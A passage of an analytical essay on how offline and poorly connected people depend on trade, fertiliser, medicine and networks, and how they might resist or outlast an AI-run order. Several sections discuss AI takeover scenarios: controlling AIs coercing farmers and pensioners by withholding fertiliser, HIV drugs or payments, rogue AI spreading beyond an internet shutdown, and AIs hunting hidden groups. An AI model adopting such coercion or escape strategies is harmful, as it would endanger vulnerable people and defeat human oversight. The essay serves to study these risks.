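Very few countries could feed their people well without trade. The University of Göttingen's *International cooperation needed for healthy sustainable diets* (2025) describes a study that compared what 186 countries produce with what their people would need for a healthy diet of seven food groups. Only one country in seven produced enough in at least five groups. Over a third produced enough in two at most, according to a summary by the food research platform TABLE, and only Guyana produced enough in all seven. ScienceAlert's *Just one nation produces enough food for itself, scientists reveal* lists six places that didn't produce enough in any group: Afghanistan, Iraq, Macau, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen.

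Nearly everyone in Qatar is online, while most people in Afghanistan are not, so a country's level of internet use is a poor guide to whether it can feed itself. But the study's standard was high, because its diet includes fish, dairy products and fruit. A country could fall short on all three and still grow enough grain to prevent starvation.

Farming villages buy food too. Many small farmers in Africa sell maize after the harvest, when they need cash, and buy some back months later when their own stores run out. A break in trade would hurt them least just after a harvest and most in the lean months before the next one.

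Farmers' use of fertiliser varies widely. Household surveys in the early 2010s found that more than three quarters of farming households in Malawi used mineral fertiliser, compared with about 3 per cent in Uganda. APRI's *The Iran Conflict and Africa's Food Security* puts average use in sub-Saharan Africa at 23 kilograms per hectare, about a sixth of the global average of 135.

Farmers who use little fertiliser have less to lose, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Clock Is Ticking* warns that using even less can have a disproportionate effect. The first few kilograms on a poor field usually add more grain than the last few on a rich one. Suppose a woman uses the average 23 kilograms of fertiliser on one hectare and harvests 1,500 kilograms of maize, with each kilogram of fertiliser adding 12 kilograms to the harvest. Without fertiliser, she would lose 276 kilograms, or 18 per cent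 of her harvest. That is more than an adult who lives mainly on maize eats in a year.

Farmers across Africa changed what they planted in 2026 after a war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Enock Chikava of the Gates Foundation, writing for allAfrica (2026), estimates that the closure cut off around a third of the world's fertiliser exports. Fuel and transport costs also rose. ReliefWeb, a UN information service, reports that Somalia, Kenya, Tanzania and Mozambique were among the most exposed countries.

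The date of such a cut matters as much as its size. Farmers have to apply fertiliser at particular points in the season and can't postpone this without permanently losing yield, according to Qu Dongyu, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), in S&P Global's *FAO warns of crop yield losses from delayed fertilizer applications* (2026). A shipment that arrives a month late may be useless until the following year. But in September, with the strait still closed, IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) described a mixed picture for global prices and supplies, so even a long closure had not made supplies run out everywhere.

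Many poor farmers depend less on the connected world for seed than rich farmers do. Small farmers in several African countries get about 90 per cent of their seed from their own harvests, neighbours and local markets. Farmers in industrial countries mostly buy theirs, and much of their maize is hybrid, which yields less if they replant its grain. A poor farmer who has switched to hybrid maize has the same problem, but not until the second season.

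### Fuel and medicine

About 2 billion people cook mainly with wood, charcoal, dung or other smoky fuels, most of which they can get nearby. They still depend indirectly on diesel, because lorries use it to bring salt, soap and fertiliser. When diesel runs short, a remote village may face higher prices and fewer deliveries within weeks. An island or desert town with diesel water pumps could run short of water as soon as its diesel ran out.

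Medicine is harder to replace. African countries import more than 70 per cent of their medicine, and more than 20 million people in sub-Saharan Africa take daily HIV drugs, most of which are made in India. If they stopped taking the drugs, the virus would usually rebound within weeks, although serious illness might take months or years to develop. A person with type 1 diabetes could die within days of running out of insulin.

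### If electricity and industry failed everywhere

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much maize, rice, soya and wheat farmers could grow if the whole world lost its electricity and, with it, most of its industry. It lists solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions, an extreme pandemic and coordinated cyberattacks as possible causes. A hostile AI could in principle carry out the cyberattacks.

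They used global farming maps to build a statistical model that relates yields to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They then removed the industrial inputs in two stages. In the first year, farmers have no electric irrigation pumps and only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides. They can still drive tractors because the world's diesel stocks, equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil, exceed the roughly 111 million tonnes that farming uses in a year. From the second year, the stocks are gone, cattle pull the ploughs, and their manure is the only added source of nitrogen.

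In the first year, average yields fall by between 15 per cent for soya and 37 per cent for wheat. After that, the losses range from 35 per cent for rice to 48 per cent for wheat and maize. Losses are largest in North America and Oceania, where they grow from about 30 per cent to almost 48. In Europe and South America they grow from 25 per cent to 44, and parts of central Europe lose up to 75 per cent. Africa loses about 26 per cent and Asia about 32, with little change between the two stages.

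The average for Africa probably overstates what a typical small farmer there would lose. It gives more weight to places that produce more, and some of the worst losses are along the Nile, where farmers irrigate, and in South Africa, which has many large mechanised farms. A family that relies on rain and hand tools has few industrial inputs to lose. But the model is least reliable for such families, because it handles very low yields poorly and the researchers had to leave out many African areas with missing data when they fitted it.

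Moersdorf and colleagues expect the real losses to be larger than their estimates, partly because their model leaves out seed and farmers' lack of experience with older methods. They also assume that some transport survives to bring supplies to farmers and food to those who need it. An earlier study, based on yields before industrial farming, put the loss at 60 per cent.

That assumption matters most to people who don't farm. A family that loses a quarter of its maize can often get by if it stops selling any, but then the townspeople who used to buy it go hungry. The world's food reserves typically last only four to seven months, and they would help only people to whom someone could still deliver food.

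### What happened when networks went down

Several countries have suddenly lost their communications, though none has lost all its industry overnight. On 15 January 2022, an undersea volcano erupted near Tonga and broke the cables that connected the country to the internet. In the BBC's *Tonga* (2022), Sulieni Layt, a Tongan living in Australia, says he normally sent money to his sister-in-law every fortnight. After the eruption, the transfer companies were offline on the main island and the outer ones. Four in five Tongan households receive money from abroad, and it pays for about 30 per cent of what households consume.

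A woman who collects this money in cash doesn't need to be online, but the office that pays her does. Payments come every fortnight, so if the office loses its connection, she could be short of cash within two weeks. A repair ship reconnected Tonga's main island on 22 February, according to Inquirer's *Tonga reconnects to world as submarine cable restored after tsunami* (2022). Crisis24's *Tonga* (2022) reported that the cable to the outlying islands could take another six to nine months to restore. The tsunami had also destroyed homes and crops and driven up the price of water, so the broken cables caused only part of the hardship.

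The Taliban authorities shut down Afghanistan's national fibre-optic network at 5 pm on 29 September 2025, and for 48 hours nobody could use the internet, make a mobile call or send a text message. *Out of reach* (2025), a report by the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), draws on interviews with 111 people in 32 of the country's 34 provinces.

The interviewees linked at least 11 deaths to the shutdown. Three children died at a hospital in Zabul whose staff couldn't ask relatives to fetch blood from the blood bank. In Badghis, five malnourished children died on the first night, when a hospital was short of staff and couldn't call in its doctors. A hospital in Laghman ran out of antibiotics and intravenous fluids and couldn't order more. Its ambulance had broken down, so a pregnant woman who was bleeding heavily waited for hours while someone travelled to the provincial centre for help. She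 survived, but her baby died. Some of these patients might have died anyway, and UNAMA did not try to count deaths across the country. But patients need a hospital that can make phone calls, whether or not they use the internet themselves.

When the Taliban cut off Afghanistan's internet in 2025, cash machines stopped and almost all banks closed. At the Pakistani border, aid workers had to register returning refugees by hand because their biometric system needed the internet, and then ran out of cash to give them. bne IntelliNews' *Afghanistan grinds to a halt as Taliban cuts off internet* (2025) reports that nearly 800 lorries, some carrying medical supplies, were stuck at a crossing from Iran. According to UN News' *Taliban internet blackout leaves Afghans in limbo while needs surge* (2025), the shutdown also hampered relief for remote communities hit by an earthquake a month earlier.

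Other people only lost time or money. A farmer told UNAMA that he had to go to the bazaar twice for things he normally ordered by phone. A woman who makes cheese and yogurt hired a taxi to visit the shopkeepers she usually called. She made no profit in those two days, but she saved the milk and protected the farmers who supplied her. The police sent messages by radio and motorcycle, which suggests that a state can keep some control for a while without its networks.

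Iran's shutdown in 2026 lasted much longer, leaving about 90 million people without the internet for most of the year up to late May, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). One stretch lasted 88 days, according to UPI's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*, and thousands of people lost their jobs. In January, the authorities also blocked calls from abroad to Iranian landlines for about 20 days, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*, so even people who didn't use the internet could lose contact with relatives abroad.

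An economist told the German broadcaster DW that the official estimate of Iran's losses from its internet shutdown was about $37.7 million a day. That is 42 cents per person per day, but online businesses lost 50 to 90 per cent of their revenue. Iran could endure such a long shutdown partly because it had its own network, which SBS's *'An old move'* describes as a slow domestic intranet that kept a few basic services going. When Afghanistan lost its internet and mobile phone service together, people there were in danger within hours.

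Rich countries have the same weakness. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describes a run of November outages in the United States that locked people out of their bank accounts and kept them off flights. A passenger with a paper ticket and no smartphone still can't board if the airline's computers are down.

### How a database can govern someone who is offline

A system can also fail people even when it works as designed. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, poor families are entitled to cheap grain from government ration shops, typically 5 kilograms per person each month. In 2016, the state began requiring a fingerprint check. A family first had to link its ration card to a member's number in India's national identity system. That person then pressed a finger on a machine in the shop, and the machine usually checked the print against a central database. If the print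 matched, the shopkeeper could hand over the grain.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports an experiment covering areas with about 15 million recipients. The state agreed to introduce the machines earlier in some randomly chosen areas than in others, so the researchers could compare the two. The checks alone did not reduce the theft of grain, and families who hadn't linked a card beforehand received about 10 per cent less than they would have otherwise.

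In 2017, the state used the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left over, and cut the shop's deliveries by that amount. Many shopkeepers no longer had the grain, sometimes because they had sold it illegally, and they passed much of the shortage on to customers. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

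In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and several co-authors reject the more favourable reading of these results, arguing that the second reform was too short-lived to change their overall verdict of "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation, but the two sides mainly disagree about whether the reduction in corruption was worth the harm. Both accept that eligible people went without food they were owed.

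The machines had this effect without being intelligent. Officials in the state capital changed a rule, and the change reached villagers through the shop that sold them rice. The officials could also reverse their changes, and they suspended the second reform within months after complaints. In separate policy advice, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend an offline alternative for people whom the system wrongly turns away. This helps only if a human shopkeeper or official has the authority to use it.

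### Three households, one shock

The worldwide loss of industry that Moersdorf and colleagues modelled would affect three offline households very differently: an uncontacted band in the Amazon, the woman with a hectare of maize, and the widow in the city flat, who has never owned a computer. The timings below are rough.

| | First week | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontacted band | No change | Loggers and miners run short of fuel | Hungry outsiders may move into the forest |
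| Maize farmer | Her phone stops working | The clinic runs out of medicine and her harvest may shrink | Tools wear out and relatives may arrive from town |
| City pensioner | Taps run dry, her pension stops and shops empty | She survives only if someone brings food and water | She probably has to leave the city |

The farmer's first serious problem would probably be a sick child, because she might lose access to antibiotics months before she lost any maize. The widow would be in danger soonest, even though she once had the best clinics and the shortest walk to a shop because she lived in the city. The uncontacted band might be safer for a while than it is now, although it would also lose any officials who patrol the edge of its forest.

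AI systems that had taken control would have good reason to avoid this shock, since they would need electricity and factories themselves. They could keep everything running and cut off only the people who disobeyed. They could stop the widow's pension by changing one line in a database. They could also keep fertiliser from the farmer's district, but the farmer might decide that losing 18 per cent of her harvest was better than obeying. She would find it much harder to refuse if her husband took HIV drugs and they could withhold those. The band in the forest buys nothing, so they would have nothing to withhold from it.

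Dependence on the connected world would therefore give AI more power over some offline people than others. The widow and many patients would have little choice but to obey, but the farmer could hold out for at least a season, and perhaps for good if her family stayed healthy. She would be poorer and at greater risk, but far from powerless.

### What the connected world needs in return

The connected world also depends on places where few people are online. The Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people do not use the internet, mines more than 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, which is used in the batteries of phones and many electric cars. Mines in Kachin State, in northern Myanmar, have supplied about half of the world's heavy rare earths, which are used in the magnets of powerful electric motors. The army has repeatedly cut off communications there during its war with local rebels.

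This gives whoever controls the mines some bargaining power, but industry may not need the people who live nearby. Large companies with heavy machinery produce most of Congo's cobalt. People who dig by hand produce a smaller share, which rises and falls with the price, and machines could take over some of their work. Manufacturers can also find substitutes. About half of the world's new electric-car batteries now contain no cobalt, although phones still generally use it.

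A battery maker can hold out longer in a dispute than the people who dig its minerals. It can use up its stocks, pay more or change its design over several months or years, while a digger who lives on each day's earnings may have no money for food by the weekend. A mining town may also buy its maize from elsewhere, which can leave its people less able to endure a dispute than farmers who sell nothing the electronics industry wants.

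Offline people are therefore vulnerable to very different degrees. An AI-run order could not ignore all of them while it still relied on the work some of them do. That protection would weaken as robots took over the digging, and people whose labour nobody needs, such as the Hongana Manyawa, have never had it.

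## Could people out of reach resist, or outlast, an AI-run order?

People whose labour nobody needs can't threaten to strike, but they might still fight an AI-run order or wait for it to fall. Villagers with few machines have beaten much richer opponents. The Taliban lost Kabul in 2001 to an American-led coalition that controlled the air and had satellites and drones. They retook the city in 2021, in a country where most people were offline, though remoteness wasn't their only advantage.

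### What resistance needs

A resistance movement has to know what it is fighting. In the invented mountain country, the villagers heard about the takeover months late and had only a trader's word for it. Governments could be unsure too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to do was find out who was behind the attack. A village has no analysts to do that, and if the clinic and the police carry on as usual, villagers may see no sign that anything has changed.

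People can coordinate without the internet, but slowly. Osama bin Laden lived for years in a house in Pakistan with no phone or internet connection and sent his messages by courier. American intelligence took almost ten years to find him, and did so by identifying the courier. Villages could use messengers to agree on a date for refusing to pay a tax, but messengers would be too slow to warn of drones due that afternoon. Phones are faster, but informers can use them too. The Taliban forced Afghan mobile companies to switch off masts at night so that villagers couldn't report fighters' movements.

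Supplies are harder to arrange. Farmers can feed fighters for a while, but medicine and ammunition usually come from elsewhere. The Taliban sheltered in Pakistan and taxed the opium trade. If AI systems controlled every powerful state, rebels would have no friendly country across the border.

They would also need weapons that could hurt their opponent, or something it wanted. A rifle is little use against a data centre on another continent. The Taliban won without destroying the American army because American voters and presidents grew tired of the war, and many Afghan government soldiers then surrendered. AI systems with robot soldiers would have no voters to satisfy and no troops who wanted to go home.

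Offline people tend to be poor and rural, more of them are women than men, and many are old or very young. This makes resistance harder, though not impossible. Women made up about a third of the fighters in Eritrea's war of independence, and an old farmer may know every path over a mountain. But a grandmother raising four children on a small plot can't easily leave for months, and a family without savings can't risk losing a harvest.

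### Connected people who can still work offline

Some of the people best able to work without the internet use it every day. In December 2015, hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled the grid. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. When criminals locked the computers of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, its 35,000 employees switched to pen and paper. Some retired workers returned to show their colleagues how to run the plants the old way.

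Armed forces and volunteers keep similar skills. The US Naval Academy began teaching navigation by the stars again in 2015, partly because of the threat of cyberattacks. After a hurricane wrecked Puerto Rico's power and phone networks in 2017, the American Red Cross asked for 50 amateur radio operators to help pass messages. Radio would be less useful for a secret revolt than for disaster relief, because anyone nearby with the right receiver can listen to the messages and work out where they come from.

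These people would matter more than offline villagers early in a takeover, because they have keys to power stations, command soldiers or know how to pay salaries from a paper ledger. A few hundred of them might be able to keep a city running without the AI systems, which a few hundred herders could not do. Villages could help by hiding and feeding them.

But skilled workers are easier to find, since their employers have their names and addresses. Their skills also disappear if nobody practises them. Norsk Hydro could call on people who remembered how the plants ran before the computers, but fewer of them are left each year. The Ukrainian engineers might not have reached the substations if the attackers had controlled the police as well as some of the computers.

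### How long AI will need human workers

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, proposed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI be called self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. Its robots would have to maintain the grid and the buildings, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power plants. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI clearly could not do this yet.

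According to RAND's extinction study, an AI would have to be able to survive without human maintainers to kill everyone, and the research group AI Impacts explains why this would be hard. The graphics chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to replace them is in engineers' heads. An AI could be confident of doing the engineers' work only if it had tried, and people might notice an attempt on that scale. AI Impacts accepts that an AI that didn't care about its own survival might act before it was ready.

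AI systems could take power well before they were self-sufficient. Cotra thinks they might keep firm control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work. Those people could refuse to work, but how quickly this took effect would vary greatly by job. If every chipmaker went on strike, only about a seventh to a fifth of the chips in use would wear out in the first year, assuming they were of all ages. Power workers could stop the machines within hours, but they would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps.

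In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long this leverage will last. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, thinks the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years is less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

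Lee's doubts come partly from watching simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small delivery robots that carried lunches around a university campus. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but still haven't. Human hands can grip an egg without crushing it, and a cut finger heals, but a robot with a worn-out elbow motor may have to go back to the factory. Lee also suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

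Cotra thinks poor brains limit robots more than poor bodies do, and AI is improving the brains quickly. Companies can't get enough chips, so they could profit from training AI on the work of chip engineers. An AI that learned fast enough could also handle an unfamiliar repair as a person would, by reading the manual, doing the job badly at first and trying again.

Even if Cotra is right about the robots' brains, their bodies still have to be manufactured. In the debate, she puts current production at thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. Suppose factories made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year. After a little more than 13 years, there would be 100 million working robots, assuming they were good enough and none wore out. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or more.

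During that time, AI could make skilled workers easier to replace. Cotra and Lee both imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces and doing what an AI tells them. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes AI-directed human labour as the first of three phases of rapid industrial growth, followed by robot factories and then nanotechnology. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to support an AI civilisation that also had millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, possibly tens of millions, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs workers on site.

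With an AI instructing him through an earpiece, a herder who lived near the mine could do a technician's job. He would no longer be offline, and for the first time he could withhold work the AI needed. But all his neighbours could do the job too, so the AI could easily replace him if he refused. The technician would lose the bargaining power that came from having rare knowledge.

### Would shutting down the internet stop a rogue AI?

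If people noticed a takeover while AI still needed them, they might try to cut it off from its computers. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. The paper examines three responses that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. One is to shut down the global internet, so that the AI can't copy itself to more computers or coordinate its existing copies.

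Vermeer doubts that shutting down the internet would work. The internet has no central off switch, and many of the companies that run it are outside the United States. Disconnecting it physically would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, as well as nearly unanimous agreement between governments. Even then, some traffic would probably still get through, and a capable AI might find routes that people don't normally use. A successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the computers it had already reached, and organise that without the internet.

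The shutdown would also do great harm, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and armies rely on the internet. Afghanistan's two-day shutdown endangered hospital patients whether or not they had ever been online, and a worldwide one would leave no unaffected country to send help. Offline people would therefore share the harm from a decision that only officials and network companies could make.

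The other two responses look no better. Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage electronics over large areas, but the walls of data centres might protect the machines inside. They could also wreck the power grids people would need to fight back, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for an attack. The last option is to release specialised AI tools that would delete the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needed. Vermeer considers these tools more precise but speculative, and warns that people could lose control of them too.

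Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, so governments should plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent such a situation. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, though these are likely to be critical in a wider strategy. They would be most useful before the AI had spread, when a few engineers might still be able to stop it.

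### Does lasting control need near-total reach?

An AI-run order that survived its first years might still have to worry about small groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he imagines that somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction with materials available everywhere. In one scenario, people can make nuclear weapons from things like glass, metal and batteries. The threat of prison would deter most people, but perhaps one in a million, or about 8,300 people today, would want to destroy a city whatever the punishment.

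Bostrom argues that states could survive such a discovery only if they could spot and stop almost anyone who began preparing an attack. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears around their neck a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global output.

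Watching only some people would do little to reduce the risk of attackers devastating civilisation. Nobody knows whether that would take one attacker, a hundred or many thousands, so Bostrom thinks halving the number of potential attackers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose a state could stop every attacker among the 76 per cent of people who are online, and none among the rest. If attackers were equally common in both groups, about a quarter would remain. That is the same as halving their number twice, so by Bostrom's reasoning the risk would fall by only 10 to 20 per cent.

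This calculation probably exaggerates the danger from offline people, since many of them would struggle to get the instructions, let alone a workshop. Bostrom is also writing about the survival of civilisation, not an AI's hold on power. He acknowledges that surveillance on this scale has very serious potential downsides. His argument would apply to an AI-run order only if a small group could make something capable of bringing that order down.

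*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology won't necessarily keep advancing. The first objection is weaker under an AI-run order, because many more people might want to overthrow a ruler than to destroy civilisation. But a ruler that controlled the world's laboratories and factories could stop a dangerous invention long before a village could copy it, which strengthens the second objection.

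In the highlights of his essay in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. Hitler lost a war. Stalin and Mao died, and their successors killed far fewer people and eventually changed the system. Caplan concludes that a regime lasts if it can solve the problem of succession. But while freer countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. He therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any move towards a world government.

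According to 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, Caplan has given a 5 per cent chance to a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over about the next century at less than 1 per cent. It is very unsure of this figure, and expects strong resistance from the rest of the world.

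On Caplan's account, a free community outside the regime matters if it can defeat the regime or make future leaders doubt it. Soviet officials compared their country with the United States and Western Europe, not with remote communities such as Siberian reindeer herders. An isolated free community without a hospital might preserve the memory of another way to govern, but it would tempt few people to change sides.

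AI could solve the succession problem altogether. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman point out that digital systems can store exact copies of their goals in many places and compare the copies to correct errors. Human successors reinterpret what a founder wanted, but an AI-run institution could consult an unchanged copy of a system that understood the founder's wishes, and use other copies to check that its current managers had not drifted from them. The researchers argue that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

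They think this would be possible if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself. The countries with the largest economies and armies could therefore create such an order without consulting people who are offline or directly controlling most of the world's population. The argument is about technical feasibility, and it depends on being able to build AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given.

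### Watching people who own no device

An order that powerful could watch people without making them wear tracking devices. Commercial satellites can already pick out objects about 30 centimetres across, and others photograph nearly all the Earth's land every day in less detail. In 2014, the anthropologist Robert Walker and two colleagues used satellite images to measure the gardens and thatched houses of five isolated villages near Brazil's border with Peru. They wanted to help protect the villagers, who had no way of knowing about the survey.

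Trees can hide a small camp, however, and a satellite can't pick up what people say. Drones can circle for hours and follow one person, but even close surveillance can leave doubts. Before the raid that killed bin Laden, American analysts spent months watching a tall man walk around the courtyard of his house but still couldn't be certain who he was.

Constant surveillance from above would therefore reveal little about what a village thought of its rulers, but more about whether it could threaten them. People can hide a meeting under a roof, but it would be much harder to hide a new road, a large furnace or a thousand men training with weapons.

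### Would a ruler tolerate a remnant?

India governs more than 1.4 billion people, but in practice it does not govern the Sentinelese. It claims their island, North Sentinel, but forbids anyone to go within about nine kilometres of it and patrols the surrounding sea. Officials used to visit with gifts of coconuts but stopped in the 1990s. In 2018, the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. India did not punish them and left his body on the island.

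The Sentinelese probably number no more than a few hundred, and their independence does not weaken the Indian government's power over anyone else. An AI-run order could leave people like them alone for the same reason. Turchin and Green think the Sentinelese might carry on unchanged even if the rest of humanity disappeared. They could outlast an AI-run order without learning it had existed, if it collapsed before it had a use for their island.

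Their freedom would depend on the ruler remaining uninterested in them. India leaves one isolated people alone, but it has approved a large port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar, an island in the same territory and home to the Shompen, most of whom avoid outsiders.

A remnant that an AI tolerates may also grow into a rival. In December 1956, Fidel Castro landed in Cuba with 81 companions to overthrow the dictator Fulgencio Batista. The army killed, captured or scattered most of them within days, and about 20 regrouped in the mountains. Castro was at first reported dead. The survivors recruited peasants, captured weapons and worked with Batista's opponents in the cities, and in January 1959 Batista fled. His soldiers had largely lost the will to fight, which might never happen to robot soldiers.

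Population growth alone would take much longer. A group of 200 people with enough land to grow by 2 per cent a year would reach a million after about 430 years. A ruler that meant to stay in power for thousands of years would have to take this growth into account, though one planning only a few decades ahead could ignore it. The group would grow faster if it took in refugees, as the hill peoples of Southeast Asia may have done, and some of the newcomers might be engineers or officers.

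But an AI-run order could limit the group's land or break up its settlements at any point, so the million people would threaten the order only if it had stopped watching them, collapsed, or been weakened by a war with another power.

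## Could isolated survivors rebuild?

If an AI-run order collapsed, the people who outlasted it could still be thousands of years from rebuilding what humanity has now. The Sentinelese might survive the loss of every city on Earth, but they make arrowheads from iron salvaged from shipwrecks and cannot smelt their own. A group can survive with food, children and some luck, but to rebuild an industrial society it would also need mines, writing, surplus grain and eventually engineers. Even with all of these, its members might have no say over their future if AI systems were still in charge.

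### When a refuge makes a difference

In Beckstead's analysis, a refuge makes a difference only if three conditions are met. A global catastrophe has to happen, the people in the refuge have to survive it, and they then have to help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could manage without them. A well-stocked bunker with 100 farmers fails the third condition if ten million farmers have survived elsewhere.

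Beckstead applies the last two conditions to six classes of catastrophe and counts uncontacted peoples among the refuges that already exist. They would rarely determine whether civilisation recovered.

| Class of catastrophe | Examples | Could uncontacted peoples make the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Runaway AI, alien invasion | No, they would probably die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | No, plenty of other people could rebuild |
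| Lasting environmental damage | Climate change, a nearby supernova | No, they would live in the same damaged environment |
| Sole survivors of intense destruction | A pandemic engineered to kill everyone | Perhaps, if the disease didn't reach them |
| Global food crisis | A supervolcano, nuclear winter | Perhaps, but they have no large food stores |
| Social collapse | A world war, a very severe pandemic | Probably not, since many farmers and hunters would survive elsewhere |

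An engineered pandemic is the best case for isolated groups. Beckstead thinks it would take a special effort to infect them all, such as spraying the disease from aircraft or spreading it through animals. But they might survive and be unable to rebuild an industrial society, which would meet the second condition and fail the third. In a food crisis, they would know how to find food without shops, as everyone did when a supervolcano erupted in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. They would still struggle if cold and darkness killed the plants and animals they eat.

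Beckstead expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive a social collapse, which would be over 800,000 people, with most of the world's houses, farms and mines still there. These survivors would lack organisation. A purpose-built refuge might help because it would have food, tools and people used to working together, all in one place. An Amazonian band is also well organised, but it is small and would have little reason to come out and direct strangers.

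Other researchers are more hopeful about refuges. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) propose putting them underground, underwater or in space. Their ideal refuge is secret, always occupied and stocked with seeds, tools and a library, and its occupants can monitor the outside world to know when to leave. Uncontacted peoples already live in their refuge and feed themselves, but they have no library, and outsiders know where many of them are. Turchin and Green argue that even a 1 per cent increase in the chance of survival would be worth considering.

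### How few people are enough?

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007), an economist, assumes that humanity could survive if 100 people remained close to one another. Hanson chose the number as a starting point for analysis, partly because groups of about 70 people seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas. That comparison may make 100 look safer than it is. *The Risk of Extinction From Non-AI Threats Seems Really Low* quotes Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, as putting the founders of New Zealand's Māori population at no more than about 70 breeding women, and so a little over twice that many people in total.

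Turchin and Green put the minimum number of survivors needed at 100 to 1,000. They also cite ecological studies that put it at about 50 for short-term survival and 500 for long-term survival. Vermeer estimated that reviving the species would take a few thousand people. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different dangers over different periods.

One danger for a small group of survivors is inbreeding, which would make the group less healthy but not necessarily kill it off. Most people carry a few gene variants that do harm only when a child inherits the same one from both parents, which happens more often when the parents are related. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied civilisational collapse for the Forethought Foundation, points out that about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago are the ancestors of today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews. Their descendants have higher rates of several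 inherited diseases. But those 350 people lived among much larger populations, so their history is weak evidence of how a group that size would manage alone.

Chance is a bigger threat to a very small group. A band of 50 might have a dozen women of childbearing age, and one epidemic or a run of difficult births could leave too few to replace the people who die. In a population of 5,000, such misfortunes would tend to even out. A small community has lasted for two centuries on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific, where about 50 people live now, but the island's earlier inhabitants disappeared.

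Small groups can also lose skills when the few people who have them die. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older Inughuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors didn't know how to make kayaks or bows, and did without them for about forty years until Inuit from Baffin Island taught them. If no other group had known how, the Inughuit would have had to reinvent both. Written instructions might help people who can read. Rodriguez looked in a bestselling survival handbook for the techniques that several doomed European expeditions had lacked, and found nearly all of them.

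A disaster would also have to leave many more survivors than humanity needs in the end. In Hanson's illustration, only one in 50 of them survives the social collapse that follows, so 5,000 people would have to live through the disaster to leave 100. Hanson thinks many thousands might be needed if those left after the collapse were scattered around the world and couldn't meet. Rodriguez is less worried about distance. If 800,000 survivors were spread evenly over the Earth's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez expects extinction to become more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

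Much of Rodriguez's optimism comes from the number of separate groups. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. A drought in Kenya won't kill people in Peru, but an AI that had worked out how to find one hidden group could use the same method to find the rest. If all 800 groups always shared the same fate, the chance of extinction would be 99 per cent.

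### What islands can offer

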